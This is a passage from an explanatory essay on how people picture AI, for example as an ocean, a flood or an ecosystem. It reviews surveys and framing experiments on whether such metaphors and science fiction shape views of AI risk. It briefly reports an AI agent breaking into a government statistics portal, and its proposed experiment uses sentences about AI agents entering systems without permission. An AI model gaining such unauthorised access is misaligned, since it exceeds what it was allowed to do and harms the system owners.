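| Unexplored realm | 200 | 1.7% | The ocean, a jungle, outer space |
| Thief | 57 | 0.5% | A grave robber |

"Lifeform" and "unexplored realm" together account for 429 answers, or 3.6 percent. Adding the animals would bring the total to 5.4 percent, but the published examples are mostly dogs and parrots, which are characters rather than places.

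The figure of 3.6 percent is probably too high for landscape metaphors alone, because many of the "lifeform" answers are about single plants rather than ecosystems. One participant, for example, compared AI to an apple, which people expect to be shiny and sweet but which sometimes has a bug hole in it. Counting only the "unexplored realm" group would give 1.7 percent, but would miss some landscapes, such as one person's winding river, which was classified as a lifeform. Even if every unsorted answer were a landscape, which is very unlikely, the total would be 13.5 percent.

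The sample also includes few older people. Cheng and colleagues describe it as nationally representative, but their appendix shows that people aged 65 and over usually made up less than 2 percent of a month's participants, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. If older people picture AI differently, all the shares could be somewhat inaccurate.

If the 3.6 percent figure held for all American adults, more than nine million of them would picture AI this way, so the image is unusual but not eccentric.

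### A pleasant ocean

Survey participants mostly used oceans and jungles as positive images of AI. Cheng and colleagues found that the "unexplored realm" answers were more about discovery than fear of the unknown. One participant compared AI to the ocean because "there is so much uncertainty and so much to discover". Another chose the Milky Way for its "wonder and beauty". A third chose a jungle because it is vast, has many connected paths and contains many forms of life. Exceptions included a black hole and a tsunami that "hit suddenly and spread out fast".

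The scientists in *Solaris* face a similar uncertainty, but after a century of it they are less cheerful about the discoveries than the survey participants, who seem to have been thinking of an ocean that rewards explorers. For most of the participants, it would therefore be wrong to read a mention of the sea as a sign of dread.

The "lifeform" answers are more varied. One participant chose a river and described it as raging when AI makes mistakes, carving the landscape when AI automates work, and running calm when the answers are accurate. Another chose a bonsai tree, which people train into shape, keep in a small pot and prune. This is the only published example in either group that includes a keeper, which slogans about floods and ecosystems usually leave out.

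None of the published examples suggests that these images came from novels. Participants did name the Terminator, Wall-E, the genie from *Aladdin* and the man behind the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*, but these are all characters. The person who mentioned the ocean gave no detail from *Solaris* or any other book. However, the published examples are only a small selection, and the full set of answers could include details from *Solaris*.

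### More friends, but no more oceans

Neither group's share changed significantly during the survey. Cheng and colleagues measured the correlation between each group's monthly share and time, which would be 1 for a perfectly steady rise and 0 for no trend. It was 0.25 for lifeforms and 0.49 for unexplored realms. With only twelve months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to count as significant by the usual standard.

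This is weak evidence that nothing changed. The "unexplored realm" group averaged about 17 answers a month, so a few more or fewer could noticeably move the line. The image may have slowly become more popular, and a survey this small would probably not have detected it.

The larger groups did change, with comparisons to a teacher, friend or assistant becoming more common and those to a computer or search engine becoming rarer. The researchers also used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each answer better than "it". By this measure, the share of humanlike answers rose by 34 percent. During the first year or so of widespread chatbot use, Americans moved towards imagining AI as a person, which makes sense because chatbots answer questions politely, as a person might.

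In a talk summarised in AIhub's *Review of “Exploring metaphors of AI”* (2025), Cheng said that people once called trains iron horses and still call part of the internet the web, but that AI has no single dominant metaphor. Tools, the most popular group in the survey, had only about a tenth of the answers, so an image with 2 percent looks less marginal by comparison.

### Do people who say "ocean" trust AI less?

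After giving their metaphors, participants rated their trust in AI by saying, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that its output would be accurate, that it would have a positive effect on most people and that it would be safe to use. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to do things like rely on its information or share their feelings with it. Cheng and colleagues then estimated how each metaphor group was related to these ratings, allowing for age, gender, ethnicity and how much people used AI.

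They found no significant link for lifeforms. Their appendix also lists "wilderness", which is not the name of any of the 20 groups. This is almost certainly an earlier name for the "unexplored realm" group, because that group is otherwise missing from the list. It had no significant link either. The estimated difference in trust was less than a tenth of a point for both groups. By comparison, people who called AI a thief scored 0.6 points lower on trust, and those who compared it to a brain or a god scored slightly higher. The appendix gives no result for animals.

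These estimates also control for how warm and how competent each metaphor sounded. If people who compare AI to the ocean trust AI partly because they find the ocean beautiful, this method would attribute most of that trust to warmth and little to the ocean metaphor itself. The groups are small, too. The researchers didn't ask whether AI might escape human control or whether governments should restrict it, so a participant who thought of AI as an uncontrollable sea could express that only through the metaphor.

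### Explaining AI to a friend in Britain

*The UK AI Compass* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,911 British adults that the polling company YouGov ran in November and December 2025. It comes from Diffusion, which advises campaigners on political messages, and its lead author is Daniel Stone, who criticised the European Parliament's flood passage. Diffusion asked people to imagine explaining AI to a friend who knew little about it, including what it does and "what it might mean for us all".

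That question doesn't ask for a metaphor. The analysts looked for figurative language in people's answers and sorted it into types called frames. They could code 2,758 of the answers, and only 6.3 percent contained no figurative language.

| Frame | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 23.8% | Brains, minds, thinking, learning |
| Machine | 21.9% | Tools, systems, infrastructure |
| Mythical | 10.8% | The supernatural, science fiction, things beyond human control |
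| Inauthentic | 8.2% | Fakes and deception |
| Power and hierarchy | 7.5% | Workplace ranks, such as a junior helper |
| Relationships | 5.3% | Friends and conversation partners |
| Animal | 4.2% | Creatures that people feed and manage |
| Journey | 2.3% | Roads, steps and paths forward |
| War | 2.3% | Battles and enemies |
| Building | 0.4% | Foundations and blueprints |
| Natural world | No figure published | Presumably floods, rivers and other natural systems |

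The figure missing from the last row, for "natural world", matters most here. Stone listed this frame in the 2024 talk that introduced the system, so the analysts presumably looked for it. Diffusion describes the top four frames as dominant, which suggests that natural images had a smaller share than the fourth frame's 8.2 percent. The published shares and the literal answers add up to 93 percent, which would leave at most 7 percent for all other frames if each answer counted once. But an answer could contain several frames, so 7 percent is only a rough ceiling.

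Diffusion nevertheless recommends natural images to campaigners. The web edition of *What the UK public thinks about AI* groups plants and ecosystems with buildings as helpful metaphors, because "you tend a garden, you maintain an ecosystem". Like the bonsai, and unlike the ecosystem in *The Invincible*, these ecosystems have a caretaker. They may be good metaphors for regulation, but Diffusion gives no figure for how many people already think of AI this way.

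The "animal" share of 4.2 percent is not directly comparable with the American share, which is less than half as large, because different things were counted. Diffusion's example of an "animal" metaphor is a tool that somebody "fed lots and lots of information", but engineers commonly talk about feeding data into a program without necessarily likening it to an animal. In the American survey, an answer mostly had to compare AI to an actual animal to be counted.

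This coding choice affects one of Diffusion's conclusions. The animal frame reached 10 percent among a group it calls Pragmatic Sceptics, well-educated heavy users of AI who worry about it. Diffusion thinks they see AI as a creature that could bite, with the regulator as its handler. A simpler explanation is that heavy users know companies train AI on data and describe this with the ordinary word "fed".

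### Who thinks of the Terminator?

The mythical frame is the closest the British figures come to a measure of science fiction. One answer in this frame reads, in full, "You're playing with fire. Terminator." Mythical language was most common among the people Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists, who make up about a fifth of the public. In this group 18 percent used it, compared with 6 percent of the group most enthusiastic about AI. Nearly all Alarmed Populists are concerned about AI, and hardly any trust the government to control it.

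The frame is broad, though, and includes the remark "It is not sentient. Yet.", which someone could make without thinking of science fiction. The share of people who were thinking of science fiction must therefore be below 10.8 percent. Diffusion's examples bring to mind fiction about robots, and none of them resembles a thinking ocean or a forbidden zone.

More than four in five Alarmed Populists also used no mythical language, so alarmed people are not mainly a science fiction audience. Because Alarmed Populists are only a fifth of the public, they gave roughly a third of the mythical answers, and less alarmed people gave the rest.

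The figures also don't show that frightening stories made anyone afraid. Watching the *Terminator* films many times might make a person worry more about AI. Someone who already worries might equally mention the Terminator as a quick way to tell a friend about that worry. Distrust of powerful institutions could also encourage both the worry and the choice of image. Diffusion sorted people into these groups partly by how concerned they were, so a link between concern and dramatic language is not surprising.

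### Do politicians picture AI differently?

Diffusion compares the public with what it calls elites, a mixture of politicians, executives, civil servants, campaigners and academics. Elites used the journey frame most, in 25 percent of their metaphors, compared with 2.3 percent of the public's. Only 5 percent of elites' metaphors used the body frame, and 8 percent used the machine frame. The web edition gives about 19 percent for journeys and 6 percent for races, apparently because it counts the two separately. Diffusion concludes that politicians speak a language the public doesn't use.

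The elite sample is small, with 465 coded metaphors from six kinds of speaker, and Diffusion calls the comparison directional. A bigger problem is that the public was explaining what AI is to an imaginary friend, while many of the elites were discussing in public what to do about it. A minister explaining AI to a relative would probably say "It's a sort of electronic brain" like everyone else, rather than talk about charting a responsible course.

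Stone's earlier work supports this explanation. The public sample for the 2024 talk was social media comments on official proceedings in Europe, Britain and the United States, and war was one of the public's leading frames. In the British survey, war accounted for 2.3 percent. Public opinion may have changed in the meantime, and the countries differ, but people arguing under a video of a hearing are also more likely to talk about battles than people explaining something to a friend.

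In the talk, Stone lists "ecosystem" among the favourite frames of campaigners and academics, but not among those of the public, the civil service or the industry. So campaigners and academics may use images of nature more than the public does, although Stone gives no percentages.

### Today's AI and tomorrow's

Both surveys asked about AI, and most participants probably thought of the AI they knew, such as ChatGPT. A calculator is a reasonable comparison for a program that helps with a spreadsheet, but it would be an odd one for a mind far beyond any human. People asked to imagine such a mind might mention oceans more often, or they might mostly say "God", which 1 percent of the Americans already said.

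The wording of the question probably affects the answers too. Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, which favours comparisons to devices with a mechanism. Asking what it is like to live alongside AI might produce more weather metaphors. Each American also gave a single best metaphor, so someone who thinks of AI as a tool at work and a rising tide at night had to pick one. People who would never think of the ocean unprompted may still find the metaphor convincing when a columnist suggests it, but only an experiment can test that.

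Researchers' categories can also hide the image of AI as a place. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, points out that existing frameworks typically contrast AI as a tool with AI as an agent. An ocean is neither, so a survey that offered only those two choices could not show how many people picture AI that way.

The answers are also getting old. The American survey ended in August 2024 and the British one in December 2025, about six months before an OpenAI agent broke into Medicare's statistics portal. People who have since read about AI agents moving through government websites may be more likely to describe AI as something that gets in everywhere.

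Both surveys cover rich countries where most people speak English, and Cheng and colleagues call their focus on one country a key limitation. AIhub also describes a project by four university teachers, some of them in Egypt, who collected metaphors from news, blogs and conversations and arranged them from human to non-human, with plants and animals in the middle. The teachers recorded only the metaphors they came across, so their collection can't show what Egyptians in general think.

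## Do metaphors change what people think about the risks of AI?

In the American survey, people who compared AI to an ocean trusted AI about as much as other respondents did. But they had chosen the comparison themselves, so their answers can't show how it affects someone who reads it in a newspaper. Researchers can test this with a framing experiment, in which they give random groups different wordings of the same matter and compare their answers. Because chance decides who reads which version, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the wording. The most debated example is about crime.

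### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group wanted enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The others mostly wanted social reforms, such as better schools.

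These answers match what people in a small preliminary survey said they would do about a real beast or virus. Those who imagined a wild animal loose in a city wanted to catch it and then cage or kill it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The students didn't seem to notice the metaphor's influence. When the researchers asked which part of the paragraph had mattered most, only 3 percent pointed to the metaphor, and nearly everyone else chose the statistics.

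In the second experiment, a single word was enough to produce the effect, with shares of 71 percent in the beast group and 54 percent in the virus group. In another, people chose which part of the problem to investigate, and 40 percent of the beast group picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. But the effect disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the paragraph. It also disappeared when people only had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a version without either word. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next.

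In two of the experiments, the metaphor changed people's answers by an estimated 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only about 8. If metaphors for AI worked equally well, one word in the first sentence of a column could affect opinion about AI more than party loyalty does.

### The effect shrinks

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported a similar effect when people chose from a list of measures. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then tried to find its source. None of the original experiments had compared both the beast and virus metaphors with a plain version, so the beast could have pushed people towards the police, the virus could have pushed them towards reform, or both. The paragraph people read also said that the city's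 "defense systems" had weakened, which might have reinforced either metaphor. Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime just "a problem", and gave half of the readers a paragraph without the supporting phrases.

They ran one experiment in Dutch, about the real city of Almere, and three in English, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The first three had only about 250 participants each. They calculated that an experiment needed at least 967 to have a good chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran the fourth with 1,026. They counted how many of each person's two favourite measures were enforcement rather than reform, which gave a score from 0 to 2. The average was 1.05 with the beast metaphor, 1.09 with the virus metaphor and 1.10 with no metaphor.

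Reading about crime changed people's minds, whichever version they read. In the second experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five measures on the list, had changed in meaning. In 2011 people had rated these programmes at 59 on a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, but by 2014 the rating had fallen to 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the programmes as reform, a difference of about 5 points appeared both in the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues and in a new one of their own. They also ran an experiment that offered only street patrols or school reform. In the beast group, 61 percent preferred patrols, compared with 53 percent in the virus group.

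The recoding is reasonable, since separate groups of people supplied the ratings. But researchers who can count the same answers in several ways are more likely to find one that supports their hypothesis, and with the old coding the combined data pointed in the opposite direction. The experiment with two options is better evidence because it avoids this problem, though its result only narrowly passed the usual test of significance. The metaphor probably affects people's answers, but by less than 10 percentage points. In the two-option experiment, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols, so party now mattered almost three times as much as the metaphor.

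Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) looked beyond crime in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combining 91 studies with nearly 35,000 participants. Each study compared a metaphorical version of a political message with a literal one. The overall effect was small (*d* = 0.11), where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

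Metaphorical words alone had an effect of only 0.04, which means that a randomly chosen reader of the metaphor would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 51 times in 100. Messages built around a comparison, such as news reports that treat an election as a military campaign, had an effect of 0.22, or about 56 times in 100. Noonan's column about the AI tsunami is closer to the second kind, because much of its argument relies on the comparison to a wave. A minister who mentions a "wave of innovation" in passing probably changes people's views very little.

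An older analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, also found a small average effect, but a much larger one when a message used a single new metaphor, early on, for something the audience already knew. Few people call AI an ocean or a jungle, so those metaphors would be fairly new to most readers.

In the political studies, Brugman and colleagues found that metaphors affected beliefs and, to a lesser extent, attitudes, but had no significant effect on what people intended to do. None of the 91 studies measured actual political behaviour. They therefore don't support the claim Cheng and colleagues use to partly justify their survey, that decades of psychological research show metaphors can unconsciously change how people behave.

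### Do nature images make people passive?

Stone objected that flood metaphors leave nobody responsible. *Reasoning COVID-19* makes a similar argument about descriptions of the pandemic as a tsunami, a wildfire and a perfect storm. This argument about what the words mean is plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence of how they affect readers.

Nature images can also encourage people to act. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, which revisits the crime experiments, gives the example of the "refugee flood", a common phrase in Europe. People build dams against floods, so the phrase makes fences look like a sensible policy.

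Hauser and Fleming (2021), in *Mother Nature's Fury*, tested the language used to describe real natural disasters in three experiments with 1,936 people. In the first, participants imagined living in a North Carolina beach town as a hurricane approached. One group read that the storm was "poised to strike", as if it were an attacker. Another read that it was "veering towards" the town, like a vehicle, and a third read a literal forecast.

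| Wording | Typical forecast of deaths (median) | Would evacuate |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 10 | 90% |
| Vehicle | 10 | 88% |
| Attacker | 21 | 96% |

The second and third experiments compared a flood described as an attacker with one described as moving like a vehicle. People expected more damage from the attacker, even when the text included a forecast of the flood's severity. The effect on their plans was less reliable. In the second experiment, 91 percent of those who read the attacker version would prepare to evacuate, compared with 86 percent of those who read the vehicle version, but in the third the difference was not significant. Across all three experiments, the attacker wording reduced the share who would stay put by about 5 percentage points.

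These results don't directly test "AI is a flood", because Hauser and Fleming described a natural thing as an enemy, while columnists describe a human product as a natural thing. Still, the experiments count against the simplest version of the passivity argument, that thinking about a force of nature stops people from acting. At least 83 percent of people planned to do something about the hurricane or flood with every wording, including those that didn't describe it as an attacker.

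They planned to get out of the hurricane's way. Nobody asked them to stop it, and nobody could have. A reader who thinks of AI as a flood might likewise learn new skills, save money or move to a safer job, but never think of writing to a regulator. The critics' worry therefore makes more sense as a claim about which actions people consider. A flood metaphor could lead people to do more to protect themselves but less to deal with the source of the risk. To test that, researchers would have to ask about the two kinds of action separately.

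Other studies of metaphor and risk don't divide neatly into active persons and passive nature either. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* summarises an experiment in which people became more willing to get a flu vaccination when the message compared influenza to a wild animal, a weed or an invading army. The weed comparison had this effect even though a weed has no intentions.

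In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe a study of cancer metaphors with the opposite result. People who read about cancer as a battle became more fatalistic than those who read about it as a journey, perhaps because armies can surrender. If this carried over to AI, stories that portray it as a wilderness people can cross might leave readers more hopeful than stories that portray it as a hostile machine.

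The closest experiment to one on describing AI as a flood may be a Chinese study about the economy, which is also a human product. *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect* compares a literal account of an economic crisis with one that calls it a landslide, and reports that the image affected people's judgments. It advises journalists to match such images to the real severity of a crisis, because the images might cause panic and "rapid and extreme decisions". Those reactions are nearly the opposite of passivity, although they don't always lead to good regulation.

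### Humanlike words for AI

Experiments on descriptions of AI have mostly tested anthropomorphic language. Many researchers object to phrases like "AI thinks". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, warns that such language can mislead the public and even scientists by making fluent answers seem to come from something that understands them.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in humanlike terms changes people's opinions of it. They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to buy or watch, and edited each article into a humanlike version and a plain one with the same content. This gave them four sets of articles. A fifth set, left unedited, warned of catastrophe. The final sample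 was 815 people living in the United States. Each person read one set, seven or eight pages long in the edited versions, and answered questions before and afterwards.

| Articles | Readers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike | 175 | Nobody fully understands "how they think". |
| Language models, plain | 162 | Nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike | 191 | "Smart engines" strongly influence what people buy. |
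| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | Companies use "complex sets of algorithms" to influence what people buy. |
| Warnings of catastrophe | 97 | AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. |

The questions covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can support the conclusion that there was no meaningful effect.

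With the two technologies combined, the data favoured no meaningful difference between humanlike and plain wording on 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control. The result was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. The evidence for language models alone is weaker. It favoured no difference on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on the question about teachers.

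In the articles on recommendation systems, the plain version made companies the subject of sentences about influencing customers, as critics like The Conversation recommend. Yet its readers gave developers about the same share of the blame for AI's mistakes as readers of the humanlike version did, a comparison that Hou and colleagues don't emphasise. Naming companies this way may be good practice for other reasons, but in this experiment it didn't noticeably change whom people held responsible. The measure was rather coarse, since people could only rank the user, the developer and the AI itself.

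The warnings of catastrophe had a much clearer effect. People who read them became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The first result is hard to dismiss, but the second is weaker than it looks because the questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, and there was no comparison group. The later questions may have drawn more doubtful answers regardless of what people had read.

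Even these articles didn't clearly change how likely people thought humans were to lose control of AI, but with only 97 readers, the evidence was inconclusive. The question matters most for images like the ocean, which are supposed to suggest that nobody is in charge, so a test of such images would need far more people.

### The message matters more than the image

Changes in what a text claims about AI have had larger or clearer effects than changes in its imagery, though some experiments changed both. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment within a nationally representative survey. Some people read a text presenting AI as social progress, and others read one presenting it as Pandora's box. The first group supported AI more. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films made no difference.

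This result is probably the closest we have to evidence that a metaphor changes opinion about AI, but the two texts differ in more than the metaphor. The "social progress" text promises benefits and the "Pandora's box" text warns of harm, so a plain warning might have worked just as well. Adding a picture of a threatening film robot to the text had no further effect, although a still picture is a poor substitute for a whole film.

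Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that the content of a message can also change support for regulation. They told 2,142 Americans about either the good or the bad effects of AI on the environment. The positive message made people more optimistic about AI's environmental effects, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise AI. It presented AI as an ordinary technology that uses electricity, not as an environment itself.

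A common objection to alarming messages, made by critics such as Heffernan, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Across three experiments, more than 10,000 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more to begin with. The experiments measured what individuals said after reading headlines, so they can't show whether journalists or legislators, who have limited time, neglect one danger for the other.

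Advice to campaigners goes further than these experiments. The FrameWorks Institute is an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social problems. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from narratives about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and explaining how people can design AI openly, to reduce bias and serve the public. The tsunami metaphor fits this advice badly, since nobody designs a tsunami. But the institute recommends changing the message as well as the words, so any effect may come mostly from the message.

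### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to compare descriptions of AI as an ocean, wilderness or ecosystem. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap and could settle much of the argument about whether these images make people passive.

Participants would read one of four versions of a short article about AI. Each would contain the same facts in the same order, and only the imagery would differ. The crime experiments suggest that the image should come in the first sentence, and the analysis by Brugman and colleagues suggests that it should run through the whole text. For example:

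| Version | First sentence | A fact later in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | AI is a fast-growing technology. | AI agents have entered computer systems without permission. |
| Ocean | AI is a rising ocean. | AI agents have seeped into computer systems without permission. |
| Wilderness | AI is a spreading wilderness. | AI agents have strayed into computer systems without permission. |
| Ecosystem | AI is a growing ecosystem. | AI agents have colonised computer systems without permission. |

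The literal version is the hardest to write. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that replacing "beast" with "problem" removes the metaphor but also makes the sentence less vivid and exciting. A separate group should therefore rate drafts of all four articles for vividness and threat, and the researchers should revise them until the ratings are close. Otherwise a frightening ocean article might have more effect than a dull technology article merely because it is frightening. Readers may also not find oceans or jungles threatening, since most of the published ocean and jungle answers in the American survey were about discovery and wonder.

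Half of each group should also read that a named company trained the agents and can switch them off. If landscape metaphors affect readers by leading them to overlook who owns the agents, the effect should be smaller among those told about the company.

Afterwards, everyone would answer several questions on each of these subjects:

- how likely AI is to cause serious harm
- whether people can control how AI develops
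- whether governments should restrict it, and whom they should hold responsible for harm
- what the participants would do themselves, such as learning new skills or contacting a politician

The researchers should announce in advance that belief in control is the main measure, because an experiment with many measures will usually find a difference somewhere by chance. They should also ask about control a week before the reading, among unrelated questions. Steen and colleagues dropped such questions from their later experiments in case answering them influenced people, but the week's gap and the unrelated questions should reduce that risk. A small fifth group of about 500 should read an openly alarming article. If even that article doesn't change people's answers, the questions are probably not sensitive enough to detect an effect.

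The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect that would matter. For comparing two averages, the standard formula is

*n* = 2 × (2.39 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *n* is the number of people in each group. The figure 2.39 sets a strict threshold for significance, which allows for comparing three images with the literal version. The figure 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if there is one.

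| Effect to detect (*d*) | Where that size comes from | People per version | Total for four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | Average for messages built around a metaphor | about 430 | about 1,700 |
| 0.10 | A shift of about 4 people in 100 across the middle of a scale | about 2,100 | about 8,400 |
| 0.04 | Average for metaphorical words alone | about 13,100 | about 52,000 |

An effect of 0.10 is a sensible target because it is slightly smaller than the 5-point differences in the crime and hurricane studies, and anything much smaller would hardly matter outside a very close vote. The researchers should contact everyone again after four weeks, because a short-lived opinion has little effect on politics. If 30 percent drop out by then, the experiment needs about 12,000 people at the start. Adjusting for the earlier answers about control could roughly halve that number if their correlation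 with the later ones is about 0.7.

If the critics are right, readers of the ocean article will see at least as much danger as readers of the literal one, but they will be less confident that AI can be controlled and less interested in rules. They may still plan to prepare themselves by learning new skills. If they want more rules instead, the flood metaphor is working as a warning, and campaigners who avoid it are giving up a useful image.

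With about 2,100 people per version, a difference of zero would rule out effects larger than about 0.06 in either direction. That would be good evidence about the effect of a single article, but not about the effect of years of headlines, which such a short experiment can't reproduce.

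## Does science fiction itself change what people think about the risks of AI?

University students in Budapest found it much easier to imagine a terrible future with AI than a good one, and many of the details they gave came from films. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates who weren't studying science or technology, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. When the interviewers asked for a very bad future, many students thought first of *The Terminator*, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and often involved little more than robots doing the housework.

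Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction on their own, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those had brought it up themselves. Most students thought the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and hardly anyone treated them as forecasts. Many thought the kinds of disasters in the films were 100 to 200 years away. A few had come to like AI more because they thought the films portrayed it so unfairly.

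The interviews are good evidence that films give people images of AI, but much weaker evidence that films make people afraid of it. Asking for a very negative future with robots practically invites people to describe a film plot. A student who worried about AI for other reasons might also mention *The Terminator* because it is a quick way to explain the worry.

The claim that science fiction changes opinions about AI could mean that fans of the genre think differently from everyone else, that a single story changes the answers people give that day, or that the stories a culture tells for decades shape its politics. Each claim needs its own evidence. The second is the easiest to test because researchers can randomly choose who gets the story.

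### How a story might persuade

Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs or attitudes caused by reading, hearing or watching a story. One explanation is that people absorbed in a plot don't stop to question it. Someone following Rohan through the canyons in *The Invincible* wants to know whether he will survive, and is unlikely to object that tiny machines could never evolve. Stories also provide vivid examples, and people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A film robot crushing a skull comes to mind faster than a biased piece of software.

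Repetition may matter more than any one story. According to cultivation theory, developed to explain the effects of television, people who keep seeing the same picture of the world come to expect the world to match it. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to people's views of machines with general, human-level abilities, examining how those views are associated with exposure to AI in news and entertainment. An association can't by itself show that the exposure caused the views.

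Experiments have found that stories can change what people believe and do. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. In 63 of them, the comparison group got no message or an unrelated one. The average effect of the stories was 0.24 standard deviations, about twice the average that Brugman and colleagues found for metaphors in political messages. The effect was 0.32 on beliefs, 0.28 on attitudes and 0.21 on behaviour. An older analysis, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016), found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes, equivalent to roughly 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations.

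| Experiments | Average effect | 95% interval | How often a random viewer or listener is more persuaded than a random person from the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 | 57 times in 100 |
| In a laboratory | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 | 59 |
| Online | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.57 | 58 |
| In everyday settings | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 | 53 |
| Measured at once | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 | 58 |
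| Measured more than a day later | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.36 | 56 |

Most people come across science fiction in everyday settings, where the average effect was smallest and might be zero. The last two rows make the effects look longer-lasting than they probably are, because those rows mostly compare different experiments. The effect shrank in nearly all the studies that measured people both early and late.

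The averages may also overstate the effect of a story like *Solaris*. Most of the experiments dealt with health or prejudice, where a story usually has a clear message. When the message was ambiguous, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the effect but not its direction, so a change either way counted as persuasion. A novel about an ocean that nobody understands has no obvious message, and some readers might finish it more worried about AI and others less.

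Stories were also not clearly more persuasive than plain messages with the same content, although only 14 comparisons tested this. A film about AI risk might therefore persuade its audience no better than a lecture would, although it may attract more people.

### Stories with a victim

Hardly any experiments have tested the effects of stories about AI. In 2023, researchers wrote short stories about harms including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, dangerous chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers gave one story to each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and measured their concern about AI before and after.

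Readers' concern rose after every story, and rose more after the versions with a victim. Readers also rated those versions as more vivid, and the researchers attributed the difference to that vividness. The difference was statistically significant but apparently small (*b* = 0.06, standard error 0.03).

Everyone in the experiment read about an AI harm, so the results can't show how much of the general rise in concern came from the stories. Some people may give a higher answer the second time because the questions have made them think about AI. The researchers also measured concern only on the day of the experiment, and the participants were volunteers on a paid survey site.

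Most of the stories were based on news reports and weren't science fiction. The exception, a hypothetical future story about a nerve agent designed by AI, was the most compelling when it included a victim. The invented future may have made it compelling, but so may the subject, since nerve agents are more frightening than faulty facial recognition.

The result doesn't count against landscape stories, because a novel about an ecosystem can have individual victims too. The tooth marks in the *Condor*'s soap are at least as vivid as a robot with red eyes. The difficulty is more that superintelligence hasn't killed anyone yet, so a writer has to invent the victim.

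A story about machines can also make them seem less strange. In one experiment, people who watched a full-length film with a humanlike robot in a main role had a clearer idea of such robots afterward than people who watched a different film.

Newer experiments suggest that a story's effect depends on how settled people's opinions are. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI system that makes distant policy risks feel closer by building personalised scenarios. Compared with an ordinary short scenario, the system shifted attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16. This may be because Americans have firmer views on science funding. Political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's answers on that subject as on satellites. If most people's views on superintelligence are still unsettled, stories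 may change them more easily now than later.

Personal stories don't always work, though. In an experiment with 1,654 American parents, some read a factual climate report and others read a letter that an AI had written in the voice of their own future child. The letter made parents more concerned for future generations, but it had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity.

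### A month after a climate story

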